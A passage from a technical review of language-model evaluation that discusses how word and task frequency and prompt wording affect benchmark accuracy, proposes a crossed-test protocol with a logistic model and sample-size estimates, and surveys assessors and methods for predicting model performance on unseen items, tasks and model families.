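| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 88.8% |

The gap is about eight points for all three models. Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model solved the rare version of a problem, it solved the common version too. That result is surprisingly consistent and needs replication, because rewording a question often changes answers from right to wrong and from wrong to right. People might also find the more complex wording harder to follow, so the gap may partly reflect difficulty.

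Wahle provides some evidence that familiarity is not the whole explanation. In a test of five models on 120 tasks, certain kinds of paraphrase improved performance even after adjusting for prompt length, word variety and closeness to training text. Researchers designing a crossed test can therefore use perplexity to describe the wordings, but should not assume that the most predictable wording is the best.

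### FreqBLiMP

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, September 2026) comes closest to a crossed test. It varies both word frequency and the way the model is asked, using the same grammatical contrasts. It extends BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

For each of the 67 constructions in BLiMP, White and Arase generated 1,000 new sentence pairs at each of three levels of word frequency, 201,000 pairs in all, by changing the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The common words appear about 3 to 300 times per million words of English, the rare ones about 0.25 to 1.6 times, and the very rare ones at most once in about six million words. These rates come from general word lists, since most of the models' training text is not public.

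They asked for each judgement in three ways:

- **Sentence probability.** The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.
- **Sentence probability with an introduction.** The rule is the same, but each sentence follows the statement "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable."
- **Yes/no question.** The prompt asks whether a sentence is acceptable, and the model passes if "Yes" gets a higher share of the probability for the grammatical sentence than for the other.

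White and Arase tested seven models without instruction tuning. When they compared sentence probabilities, average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points from common to very rare words. It fell by 0.8 points with the introduction. With yes/no questions it fell by 2.8 points, excluding one small model that scored close to chance. Differences between constructions were much larger than these average drops. The table gives averages for the other six models.

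| Construction | Sentence probability, common → very rare | Yes/no question, common → very rare |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a verb's object | 66.6% → 65.0% | 87.0% → 72.6% |
| Causative verbs | 73.3% → 73.2% | 93.1% → 83.9% |
| Passives | 79.9% → 65.8% | 91.4% → 76.3% |
| Agreement with regular plurals | 91.1% → 87.4% | 95.8% → 96.7% |

The first row concerns verbs such as "eat", which can stand without an object, and "devour", which needs one. A tester who compared only sentence probabilities would conclude that rare words hardly matter here, while one who asked yes/no questions would find that they lower accuracy by 14.4 points. The small drop with the first method is partly a floor effect. Guessing gives 50%, so accuracy could fall only 16.6 points before reaching chance with the first method, compared with 37 with the second. But the lower starting point doesn't explain the whole difference,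 because the models lost about a tenth of their margin over chance with the first method and nearly two fifths with the second.

Agreement with regular plurals shows the opposite pattern. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points when measured by sentence probabilities and rose slightly when measured by yes/no questions. The difference was larger for Gemma 4 31B on sentences that leave out a repeated noun, such as "Ann saw one big dog and Bob saw several". Its accuracy fell from 60.9% to 37.5% on sentence probabilities but stayed at about 92% on yes/no questions. Neither method is therefore always more sensitive than the other.

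White and Arase found the largest drops on tests that depend on a property of a particular word, such as whether a verb takes an object. Performance on agreement, which depends on visible endings, held up well. This fits Yu and colleagues' earlier results on nouns. Rare words sometimes even helped. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" makes a model more likely to choose the wrong verb, and replacing "sergeants" with a rare noun reduces this effect.

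Some of the decline comes from faulty or unclear items. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 constructions. On the constructions where models had declined, the speakers could not decide in 15.6% of cases with common words and 32.5% with very rare ones. When they did decide, they chose the intended sentence 97.7% of the time for common words and 87.7% for very rare ones. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two speakers had answered as intended, the models' drop on yes/no questions shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2. Rare words also split into more tokens, but the overall decline on sentence probabilities remained after White and Arase matched sentences by token count.

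The choice of method mattered even more for instruction-tuned models. The tuned version of Gemma 4 31B averaged 58.9% when scored by sentence probabilities and 88.3% when scored by its answers to yes/no questions. The yes/no score is the better guide for someone who plans to ask a chatbot to check grammar.

FreqBLiMP is not yet a full test of task frequency and wording. It varies the frequency of words within a task rather than the frequency of the task itself, and its yes/no method changes the scoring as well as the wording. Only the comparison between prompts with and without the introduction changes the wording alone.

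### A protocol for a crossed test

The following procedure combines methods from several studies:

1. Choose several pairs of common and rare tasks. Counts are often reliable only to within a factor of ten, so the frequencies in each pair should differ by a factor of about 100.
2. Match the items so that both tasks in a pair have the same correct answers, and record the output probability of each answer.
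3. Collect wordings from the people who will use the model, for example from past requests, and adapt them to every task. If a wording names a familiar setting, add a control with a neutral sentence of similar length. Check that the same answer key holds for all the wordings.
4. Try a few dozen items in every combination of task and wording, and adjust the difficulty until accuracy is between roughly 20% and 90% in all of them.
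5. Before the main run, set aside some items, some wordings and some whole task pairs, and write down the planned analysis.
6. Collect answers to the remaining items under every remaining wording, score them all by the same rule and check a sample by hand.
7. Fit a statistical model to these results, use it to forecast the results on the held-out material, and only then run that part of the test.

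In the third step, where the wordings come from affects which users' experience the test predicts. *Say It Another Way* (2025) generates paraphrases based on how users write, and reports that Gemma 3 12B scored 56.7% on the original MMLU questions, 55.5% on controlled paraphrases and 54.3% on uncontrolled ones. These small average changes do not rule out larger changes on rare tasks.

For the fifth step, all versions of an item should stay on the same side of the split. Kang and colleagues did this with their scrambled four-character expressions, each of which appeared in 23 orders. If they had used some orders of an expression to fit their statistical model and others to check it, the model could have scored well by learning which expressions were easy.

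Full crossing of prompt components also has a published example. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, had 13 open models answer personality questionnaires as one of five invented people. They used five versions each of the person's description, the instruction, the question and the symbols for the answer options, which made 625 prompts for every person and question. They then compared how much of the variation in answers came from wording and symbols (*A*) and how much from the person the model was meant to imitate:

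$$\text{artifact share}=\frac{\sum_{k\in A}R_k^2}{\sum_{k\in A}R_k^2+R_{\text{person}}^2}$$

Here *R*ₖ² is the share of the total variation that component *k* explains. Even for the largest models, with 14 billion parameters, the artifact share exceeded 50% on some questions. Much of the variation came from interactions between components, which a tester would have missed by varying one component at a time. Some of the smallest models barely reacted to certain changes, which Schwager and colleagues attribute to a failure to process the changed part of the prompt, not to robustness.

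A tester could replace the five people with five levels of task frequency, but to measure accuracy would also need to replace the personality questionnaire with tasks that have correct answers. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully verify that two prompts mean the same thing, so they settled for variants that researchers might realistically write.

| Part of the protocol | Published example | What remains a proposal |
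|---|---|---|
| Matched common and rare tasks | McCoy and colleagues | Several pairs under many wordings |
| Control for an added sentence | McCoy and colleagues | The same control on rare tasks |
| Frequency crossed with the way of asking | White and Arase | Task frequency in place of word frequency |
| Fully crossed prompt components | Schwager and colleagues | Accuracy as the outcome |
| Versions of an item kept together | Kang and colleagues | Held-out wordings and task pairs, fixed in advance |

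Nobody appears to have run the whole procedure, so its value for prediction is untested. The accuracy range in step 4 and the frequency ratio in step 1 are rules of thumb.

### A statistical model for the results

The analysis has to separate the effect of frequency from those of output probability, wording and differences between items. A logistic model does this by predicting the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of answering correctly. For task *t*, item *i* and wording *w*,

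$$\ln\frac{p_{tiw}}{1-p_{tiw}}=\beta_0+\beta_1F_t+\beta_2O_i+\beta_3W_w+\beta_4F_tW_w+u_i+v_w$$

The terms are as follows:

- *F*ₜ is the logarithm of the task's frequency.
- *O*ᵢ is the log-probability of the correct answer as text.
- *W*𝓌 describes the type of wording, for example 0 for a familiar wording and 1 for an unfamiliar one. It could also be the perplexity of the instruction.
- β₄ is the interaction. If it is positive, unfamiliar wording does less damage to common tasks than to rare ones.
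- *u*ᵢ and *v*𝓌 are random effects. They allow some items and wordings to be easier than their measured features predict.

If *W* is perplexity, the tester should calculate it without the test input. A message in a rare cipher has high perplexity however the instruction is worded, so including it would make *W* depend on task frequency as well as wording.

With several task pairs, the statistical model also needs a random effect for each task. Otherwise, 200 items from one rare task count as 200 independent pieces of evidence about rarity. Letting the effect of frequency vary between individual wordings similarly guards against counting items that share a wording as independent evidence.

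Published analyses have used parts of this model. McCoy and colleagues used a random effect for each item in the Celsius experiment, and included output probability in most of their comparisons of common and rare tasks. Kang and colleagues included log frequency in a logistic model and estimated its coefficient at 0.42 after adjusting for script and grammatical structure. The full equation, with its interaction between task frequency and wording, is a proposed extension of these analyses.

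Two practical problems are likely. If the model gets every item wrong in one condition, the log-odds there are infinite and ordinary logistic regression fails. To handle this, McCoy and colleagues added a weak prior assumption that very large effects are unlikely. The predictors can also be so closely correlated that the regression cannot separate their effects. For this reason, the researchers had to drop either input or output probability in one of their tasks.

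The tester should estimate the interaction between task frequency and prompt wording directly rather than infer it from separate significance tests. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 decoded rot-13 significantly better than rot-2. With a prompt that demonstrated step-by-step reasoning, this difference was no longer significant, but the difference between rot-13 and rot-12 was. A difference can lose significance without changing much, so these results do not show whether the prompt reduced the effect of frequency.

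### Points or log-odds?

An invented example shows how to read the interaction. Suppose a model is tested on a common and a rare task under two wordings:

| Task | Wording A | Wording B | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 84% | 6 | 0.54 |
| Rare | 70% | 50% | 20 | 0.85 |
| Interaction | | | 14 | 0.31 |

Switching from A to B costs the rare task 14 points more than the common one. In log-odds, the difference is about 0.31. If the common task is 100 times as common as the rare one and *F* is a logarithm to base 10, β₄ is about 0.15. (A model with random effects would usually give a somewhat larger figure than one calculated from the averages.)

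If there is no interaction, the predicted score for the rare task depends on the scale. If wording B lowered accuracy on both tasks by the same number of points, the rare task would score 64%. If it lowered both by the same amount in log-odds, the rare task would score about 58%, because a given change in log-odds changes accuracy more near 50% than near 90%. So about 6 of the 14 points come from the shape of the logistic curve, and the other 8 are an interaction on either scale.

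The choice of scale can even reverse which task appears more affected by wording. If wording B lowered accuracy from 95% to 90% on a common task and from 60% to 50% on a rare one, the drop in percentage points would be twice as large for the rare task, but the drop in log-odds would be larger for the common task (0.75 compared with 0.41).

Kang and colleagues showed how much the choice can matter with real data. They tested common and rare expressions with three prompts, each of which gave less help than the one before.

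| Help in the prompt | Common expressions | Rare expressions | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 61.3% | 18.9% | 42.4 | 1.9 |
| Reduced | 19.7% | 7.3% | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Minimal | 8.3% | 3.9% | 4.5 | 0.8 |

The advantage of common expressions shrank by about 90% when measured in percentage points but by less than 60% in log-odds. Much of the fall in percentage points is a floor effect. The prompts were not strict rewordings, because they differed in the help they gave. In a separate check in the same paper, models did better when the prompt asked only for the expression. That result is hard to reconcile with the steep drop in this table.

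A firm that wants to know how many extra mistakes a wording will cause needs the effect in percentage points. Log-odds are usually better for comparing models with very different average accuracy. A tester who publishes accuracy for every combination of task and wording lets readers calculate both.

### Sample size and cost

Interactions need far more data than simple gaps. In the invented example, about 60 independent items per task would be enough to detect the 20-point gap between common and rare tasks under wording A, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success. For the 14-point interaction, the number per combination of task and wording is

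$$n\approx\frac{7.85\sum_{c=1}^{4}p_c(1-p_c)}{(\text{interaction})^2}=\frac{7.85\times0.684}{0.14^2}\approx274$$

where *p*꜀ is the accuracy in each of the four combinations. Detecting the interaction of 0.31 in log-odds would take over 2,200. Matched items reduce these numbers. If a model's answers to the same item correlate at 0.4 across the four combinations, about 165 items are enough for the interaction in points.

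These figures apply only to the two wordings tested. To draw conclusions about familiar and unfamiliar wordings in general, the tester needs several of each. Suppose the gap between common and rare tasks varies from one wording to another with a standard deviation of 10 points. With *k* wordings of each type, the standard error of the interaction cannot fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times10^2}{k}}$$

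however many items the test has. That is 6.3 points with five wordings of each type, barely small enough to detect an interaction of 14 points, and 3.2 points with twenty. The number of task pairs sets a similar limit. Once each combination has a reasonable number of items, extra money is therefore better spent on more tasks and wordings.

A test with six task pairs, 150 items per task and ten wordings needs 18,000 responses from each model. If a reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens per response, that is 90 million tokens, or $900 at $10 per million. Scoring probabilities is much cheaper because the model generates no text. White and Arase's final evaluation of ten models, with about 1.2 million sentence scores for each, took roughly 320 hours of processing on Nvidia H100 chips. Multi-prompt estimation could cut the number of responses, provided its statistical model includes the interaction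 between frequency and wording.

Writing and checking the items may cost more than running them. In the human check of FreqBLiMP, three people made 2,160 judgements on 720 pairs. Only 540 of those pairs came from FreqBLiMP, about 0.3% of that benchmark, and the other 180 came from the original BLiMP. A tester with a limited budget should have people check the rare items first, because native speakers most often found those unclear.

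## Predicting success on unseen items

A test score, even one reweighted for a user's mix of common and rare work, is an average over many items. A firm that wants to know whether a model will handle one particular request needs a forecast for that request. Researchers make such forecasts with an assessor, a second model that predicts whether a given language model will answer a given item correctly. Building and using one takes four steps:

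1. Run the language model on several thousand items and record which ones it gets right.
2. Describe every item with the same list of features, such as the words in it or a rating of how much reasoning it needs.
3. Train a classifier on these records to predict success from the features.
4. Work out the features of a new item and give them to the classifier, which returns a probability of success.

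Because the language model does not have to run on the new item, the firm could use an assessor to send easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model or a person.

### Measuring the quality of the forecasts

An assessor should give higher probabilities of success to the items that the language model gets right than to the ones it gets wrong. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher probability.

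Suppose an assessor gives five items probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the language model gets the first, second and fourth right. The three successes and two failures make six pairs of one success and one failure. The assessor gives the success a higher probability in five of them. It gets the other pair wrong because it gave 0.6 to the failure and 0.5 to the success. The AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing at random would give about 0.5.

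The probabilities should also match how often the model succeeds. To check this, researchers sort the predictions into bins, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of items the model got right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b-\text{average prediction}_b\bigr|$$

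Suppose an assessor predicts an 80% chance of success on each of 100 items, of which the model gets 70 right, and a 30% chance on each of another 100, of which it gets 35 right. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is their average, 7.5 points. The error in the forecast for all 200 items can't be larger than that. Here it is only 2.5 points, because the assessor predicts an average accuracy of 55% and the true figure is 52.5%.

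An assessor can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. One that predicts the model's average accuracy for every item would have a calibration error close to zero on similar items, but an AUROC of only 0.5. Halving all of an assessor's probabilities would leave its AUROC unchanged but make its forecasts far too low.

### ADeLe's demand ratings

Most assessors work from the text of an item, which makes their predictions hard to interpret. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead describe each item by the demands it places on whoever answers it, in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Nature, April 2026). Their test set, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

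They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5+. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. For most of the knowledge rubrics, level 1 corresponds to elementary school and level 5+ to graduate study. The other two rubrics cover features that can make an item harder without requiring more ability or knowledge:

- **Volume** is the time a competent person would need to read and complete the task.
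- **Atypicality** is how unusual the item is.

A nineteenth feature, unguessability, is how hard it is to get the answer by luck. It is low for questions with only a few options.

OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to every item, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 items per rubric, with three people rating each item, and then settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with these final human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good.

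Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an old model without instruction tuning, to 84% for o1. For each model, they trained a separate assessor, a random forest that estimates the probability that the model will answer an item correctly. A random forest combines the estimates of many decision trees, each of which sorts items by a series of questions such as "Is the logical reasoning level above 3?" Once the ratings were available, training and checking an assessor took about four seconds on a laptop processor.

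They compared the forest with two assessors that used the text itself. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for about 300 hours on a graphics processor to predict success from the question. The other was a random forest that received the average of the question's word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.

In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Zhou and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.84 for both the demand ratings and the fine-tuned model. The demand ratings had a lower calibration error, 0.01 compared with 0.04. The Nature paper gives the same figures. The table adds the preprint's results for tasks and benchmarks that the researchers left out of the assessors' training data. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to models with higher accuracy.

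| New items come from | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the training data | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| Unseen tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| Unseen benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.48 (0.11) |

The ratings were no better than the text at separating successes from failures on familiar tasks, but they were better on new ones. The word vectors did slightly worse than chance on unseen benchmarks, probably because the forest had learned which words went with easy and difficult items in particular benchmarks. Reasoning demands apparently predict success on new benchmarks better than vocabulary does.

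An AUROC of 0.75 means that the assessor ranks a success above a failure in three out of four pairs. That is enough to help a firm decide which requests to check first, but many individual forecasts will be wrong. The low calibration error is more encouraging for predicting average accuracy on a new set of items. That error is an average over many benchmarks and models, so it could be larger for a single benchmark.

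Prediction got worse mainly for reasoning models. The AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unseen benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues give two likely reasons. The benchmarks cover different combinations of demands, so the training data may contain few items similar to those in a held-out benchmark, and there are too few very difficult items to show where the strongest models fail. Models released since then are stronger than o1, so an assessor for them would need harder items.

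GPT-4o was the most predictable of the tested models when it was also the rater. It was still the most predictable when Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis with ratings from DeepSeek-V3 in the paper's supplement, and the average AUROC was almost the same. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o was the most predictable because its ratings partly reflected its own weaknesses.

Item selection probably affects the results too. The researchers excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones, and dropped about 12% of the remaining items because two model judges did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. Many requests from real users would fail these criteria.

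### How an atypicality rating differs from a corpus count

The atypicality rubric asks how unlikely tasks are to "appear in various sources (internet, textbooks, tests)" and how unlikely it is that a model has memorised the specific item. These are some of its examples:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 2 |
| 2 | 21251 + 2835 |
| 3 | The sum of a 16-digit and a 17-digit number |
| 4 | A puzzle about five characters who always lie or always tell the truth |
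| 5+ | A poem in fifty African languages, with a rule for how many times each line uses the letter "e" |

Unlike a corpus count, an atypicality rating is a language model's estimate of how common something is, made without searching any text. It can therefore be used when the training text is secret, and the model may recognise a reworded version of a well-known riddle that a string search would miss. But the rating has no unit, so the step from level 3 to level 4 doesn't correspond to a known difference in frequency, and nobody can trace the estimate to its source by rerunning a query.

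The rating also combines the frequency of the task, the novelty of the specific item and the unusualness of the wording, which earlier sections kept apart. A common task with unusual numbers could therefore get the same level as a rare task with ordinary ones. One of the level 4 examples is a simple question in elaborate language. It mentions "neurolinguistic processing models" but, according to the rubric, only asks where in the brain activity rises when people learn new words.

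The three addition examples also confound frequency with difficulty. The rarer sums are longer, so a model could fail at them because they need more steps. McCoy and colleagues designed their matched pairs to avoid this problem. Comparison with human raters does not help here, because people have no access to the training text either. They can agree with GPT-4o that an item looks unusual when it was common in training.

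### What atypicality adds to the forecast

Zhou and colleagues included atypicality mainly to account for contamination, which inflates a score when the model has seen test items or similar ones in training. A test designer needs to know the incremental validity of atypicality, meaning whether it improves a forecast that already accounts for an item's other demands.

The supplement reports each feature's importance to the forests, which the researchers measured by shuffling that feature's values among the items and recording how much worse the predictions became. Atypicality ranked tenth of the 19 features. When they grouped the models by developer, it ranked eighth for OpenAI's and Meta's models and tenth for DeepSeek's. Its importance for OpenAI's models was 0.051, about half that of the top feature, a rating of how well the answerer must know the limits of their own knowledge.

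These scores cannot show what atypicality adds, because it correlates strongly with other demands. Suppose two features were exact copies of each other. A forest would use one in some trees and the other in the rest, so shuffling one would harm its predictions less than shuffling both. Each would look moderately important, yet a forest retrained without one of them would predict just as well. Removing both might make the predictions much worse. A middling score is therefore compatible with atypicality adding nothing, and a low score would not prove that atypicality carries no useful information.

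Retraining the forest on different sets of features gives better evidence. The table shows the supplement's average AUROCs for the retrained forests, with the full feature set for comparison.

| Features | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Without atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
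| The six most important | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| A single rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone predict success fairly well on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that features unrelated to ability account for much of the success on existing benchmarks. But the other 16 ratings already contain nearly all of this information. Adding the three features to those ratings raised the unrounded AUROC by only 0.012 on familiar and unseen tasks and by 0.016 on unseen benchmarks.

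The improvement from atypicality alone would be

$$\Delta_{\text{atypicality}}=\text{AUROC}_{\text{all 19}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{all except atypicality}}$$

None of the comparisons in the table isolates the effect of atypicality. It accounts for at most the full increase of 0.012 to 0.016, provided that adding volume and unguessability to the other ratings does not make the forecast worse. Its share may well be smaller, since unguessability ranked second in importance. A forest using only the six most important features, which do not include atypicality, came within 0.005 of the full set on unseen benchmarks. Atypicality therefore probably improves these forecasts only slightly, and it may not improve them at all.

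Task frequency may still have a substantial effect on accuracy. ADeLe's items range from simple date questions to olympiad mathematics, and differences in difficulty that large can easily hide the effect of frequency. Atypicality also has a limited range, because every item in ADeLe comes from a benchmark and, under the rubric, the rater should give anything found in standard tests or benchmarks a level below 5. A feature that varies little can't improve a forecast much, even if it would matter a lot for a user with unusual requests. Errors in the ratings would reduce its apparent value further.

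The overall difficulty rating is a strong baseline. GPT-4o produced it by answering one question about each item's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5. On unseen benchmarks, this rating alone predicted success better than atypicality, volume and unguessability together. Anyone who proposes atypicality as a measure of rarity should show that it improves on such a rating.

Two further checks would make the evidence clearer. First, GPT-4o could rate items in matched pairs, such as the same sentence encoded in rot-13 and rot-12. If both versions got the same atypicality level, the rating would not reflect the difference in their frequency, which is more than 100 to 1. Second, researchers could train assessors for a model whose training text is public and compare versions that use atypicality, corpus counts or neither.

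### Predicting a prompt's score from its wording

ADeLe's ratings describe what an item requires, so two very similar phrasings of a question would usually get the same levels, as the supplement points out. If the model answers one phrasing correctly and the other incorrectly, the assessor cannot predict the difference from those levels, but it might be predictable from features of the wording.

Motger, Miaschi and colleagues tested this on one software engineering task in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (August 2026). In the task, a model labels a software requirement as functional or non-functional. For example, "the system shall validate the input" is functional because it describes something the software does, while a limit on response time is non-functional.

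The prompt included a definition of each label. The researchers started with 100 pairs of definitions and had the language model Qwen3 32B rewrite them while varying 30 measurable properties, such as sentence length and the number of subordinate clauses. This produced 9,000 versions of the prompt, all with the same instructions and solved examples. Five open models then used these prompts to label 625 requirements.

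A program measured 124 linguistic features of each prompt, and regression models used them to predict the prompt's score. The features explained 38% to 42% of the variation in scores, depending on the performance measure. Explaining 40% of the variation (*R*² = 0.40) corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63 between predicted and actual scores.

The share of compound words, the density of conjunctions, and the length of words and sentences were among the features that mattered across models. Vocabulary variety made no useful difference. Motger and colleagues note that the patterns that lowered performance overlap with those that make text harder for people to understand. This suggests that plain definitions are a sensible default, but leaves open whether the models had trouble with unfamiliar wording or with complicated sentences.

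The result concerns differences between prompts in their overall scores on the same 625 requirements, so it does not predict which requirements a model will label correctly. If all the prompts scored within a few points of one another, explaining 40% of the variation would matter little in practice. The study also covers a single task with two possible answers, and only the definitions changed. Rewriting a definition can slightly shift the boundary between the labels, so some of the features may reflect changes in meaning.

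The 9,000 versions come from only 100 pairs of definitions, so a researcher who wants to forecast results on prompts written from scratch should keep all versions of a pair on the same side of the split, as with the versions of an item in a crossed test. To forecast results on another task, the researcher would also need to hold out tasks.

A test that crosses task frequency with prompt wording could supply training data for an assessor that uses both kinds of feature. Each row would describe one item under one wording, listing the item's demand ratings and frequency and the prompt's linguistic features. A random forest could then learn, for instance, whether long sentences lower accuracy mainly on rare tasks.

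### Predicting scores from a description of the task

A research team may want to know whether a planned benchmark would be too easy before paying people to write its items. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) studied how well a language model can predict a benchmark score from a written description of the task and the test set-up.

One study collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers and converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. For each result, a language model wrote a description of the task, the source of the data, the scoring method and the prompting method, leaving out the name of the dataset and any results. Other language models then read the descriptions and predicted the scores.

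| Predictor | Average error, 2023–2024 results | Average error, 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the average score | 21.4 points | 23.0 points |
| Regression on text embeddings (best of two) | 19.9 points | 21.2 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.6 points | 19.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 points | 14.8 points |

GPT-5's errors were about a third smaller than those from guessing the average, and its predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.69 for the earlier results and 0.62 for the later ones. An error of nearly 15 points is still large. If GPT-5 predicted 70%, a true score of 55% or 85% would not be surprising. GPT-5 also did better than seven doctoral students in a small comparison. The students made 140 predictions from the same kind of description, and their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average.

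Memorization of published results is unlikely to explain most of GPT-5's success, though the model might have recalled some of them even without the names of the datasets. Its error was almost the same for papers from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended, and only slightly higher for newly introduced datasets than for established ones (15.1 points against 14.7).

Predicting which of two test sets would be harder worked better than predicting exact scores. Park and colleagues compared parts of the same dataset, using the same model, scoring and prompting method. GPT-5 identified the harder part much more often than chance, and more often still when the true scores were far apart. A designer could use such forecasts to choose which planned tasks to try first, for example to avoid spending money on one that every model would find easy.

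The descriptions included clues to difficulty, such as the number of possible answers and the amount of reasoning involved, but no estimate of how often the task appears in training text. GPT-5 may have inferred something about frequency from the descriptions or relied entirely on other clues. A tester could find out by adding corpus counts to half of the descriptions and checking whether the prediction errors shrink. Without the counts, forecasts for matched tasks such as rot-13 and rot-12 could be little more than guesses, because their descriptions would be nearly identical.

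## Predicting results on unseen tasks and models

An assessor forecasts results for a language model that has already answered thousands of items. But someone choosing between models often has only published benchmark scores to judge which will do best on work that no benchmark covers. Controlling task frequency and prompt wording is worth the effort if it makes scores better predictors of performance on such work.

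### Original and revised benchmarks

In the closest published test, Gevers and Daelemans ran 23 open models from six families on four common-sense benchmarks and a revised version of each. Two revisions paraphrase the original items, and the other two leave out faulty ones. Their criteria were eight outside tasks that require similar everyday knowledge. In a false-belief task, for example, a model must work out what a character believes when the facts have changed without the character noticing. Another, TRIP, is about the physical consequences of a series of actions.

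If a revision improves a benchmark, the benchmark's ranking of the models should agree more closely with their ranking on the outside tasks. The table shows the rank correlation for accuracy, averaged over all eight outside tasks.

| Benchmark | Original | Revised | Type of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.343 | 0.250 | Paraphrased (WinoWhat) |
| Physical IQA | 0.379 | 0.373 | Paraphrased |
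| HellaSwag | 0.340 | 0.335 | Filtered |
| Social IQA | 0.279 | 0.282 | Filtered |

Three of the revisions ranked the models much as the originals did, so they predicted results on the outside tasks about as well. WinoWhat, which paraphrases WinoGrande's questions about what an ambiguous part of a sentence refers to, was a much weaker predictor of results on the false-belief task. Its correlation with that task was 0.351, compared with 0.883 for WinoGrande.

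With 23 models, rough 95% intervals are 0.74 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.883 and −0.07 to 0.67 for the correlation of 0.351. The intervals don't overlap, but this was the clearest of 32 comparisons, and models from the same family are not independent evidence. Noise from having too few items probably didn't cause the difference, since both versions have about 1,000. For random noise alone to reduce the correlation from 0.883 to 0.351, WinoWhat's reliability would have to be less than a sixth of WinoGrande's.

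Gevers and Daelemans infer that WinoWhat, the paraphrased version of WinoGrande, captures different behaviour from the original. That does not make WinoGrande a better measure of common sense. Scores on a corrected set of MMLU questions about algebra, logic and college mathematics also predicted the false-belief results, so WinoGrande may have predicted those results well partly because it reflects general ability. Gevers and Daelemans helped to create WinoWhat, so they had no obvious reason to favour WinoGrande.

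Even the better benchmarks were poor guides for choosing a model. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on an outside task by about six places on average, compared with 7.7 if the rankings were unrelated.

### Leaving out a model family

Models in a family usually share much of their training text and many of their developer's methods. If a researcher holds out one Qwen model but uses four others to build the forecast, the forecast can pick up habits that all Qwen models have. It may then fail for a model from another developer. Leave-one-family-out testing avoids this:

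1. Set aside every model from one family.
2. Use the other five families to fit a regression that predicts accuracy on an outside task.
3. Predict the accuracy of each model in the family that was set aside.
4. Repeat for the other families, and compare all 23 predictions with the true results.

Gevers and Daelemans first gave the regression only each model's size and its scores on three benchmarks unrelated to common sense. Then they added the commonsense scores. They measured the quality of the predictions with

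$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_m(y_m-\hat{y}_m)^2}{\sum_m(y_m-\bar{y})^2}$$

where *y*ₘ is model *m*'s accuracy, *ŷ*ₘ is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average accuracy. A negative value means that guessing the average for every model would have worked better.

The best set of commonsense scores raised *R*² from −0.28 to 0.48 for the false-belief task and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP, so commonsense scores can add information that carries over to new families. But every version of the regression did worse than guessing the average for recognising types of sarcasm and for CEI, a task about social situations.

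The revised benchmarks were no better than the originals in this test either, and using both versions together rarely improved on the better one alone. A separate analysis that adjusted the correlations for model size, model family and unrelated benchmarks found no statistically significant link between any commonsense benchmark and any outside task. With so many adjustments and only 23 models, that analysis could easily have missed a real link.

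### What the study leaves open

A paraphrased benchmark still has only one wording per item, so there is no reason to expect its scores to be more reliable than the original's. This study did not average scores over several wordings. The regressions that used both the original and revised versions came closest, but two of the four revisions only removed items and so added no new wordings. The revisions also did not control how common the tasks or their content were in training text.

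Some of the outside tasks are very small. The largest has 201 items, but CEI has only 31, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points for a model at 50% accuracy. If the models' true accuracies also had a standard deviation of 9 points, half of the variance in their scores would be noise, and a true correlation of 0.70 would show up as about 0.50.

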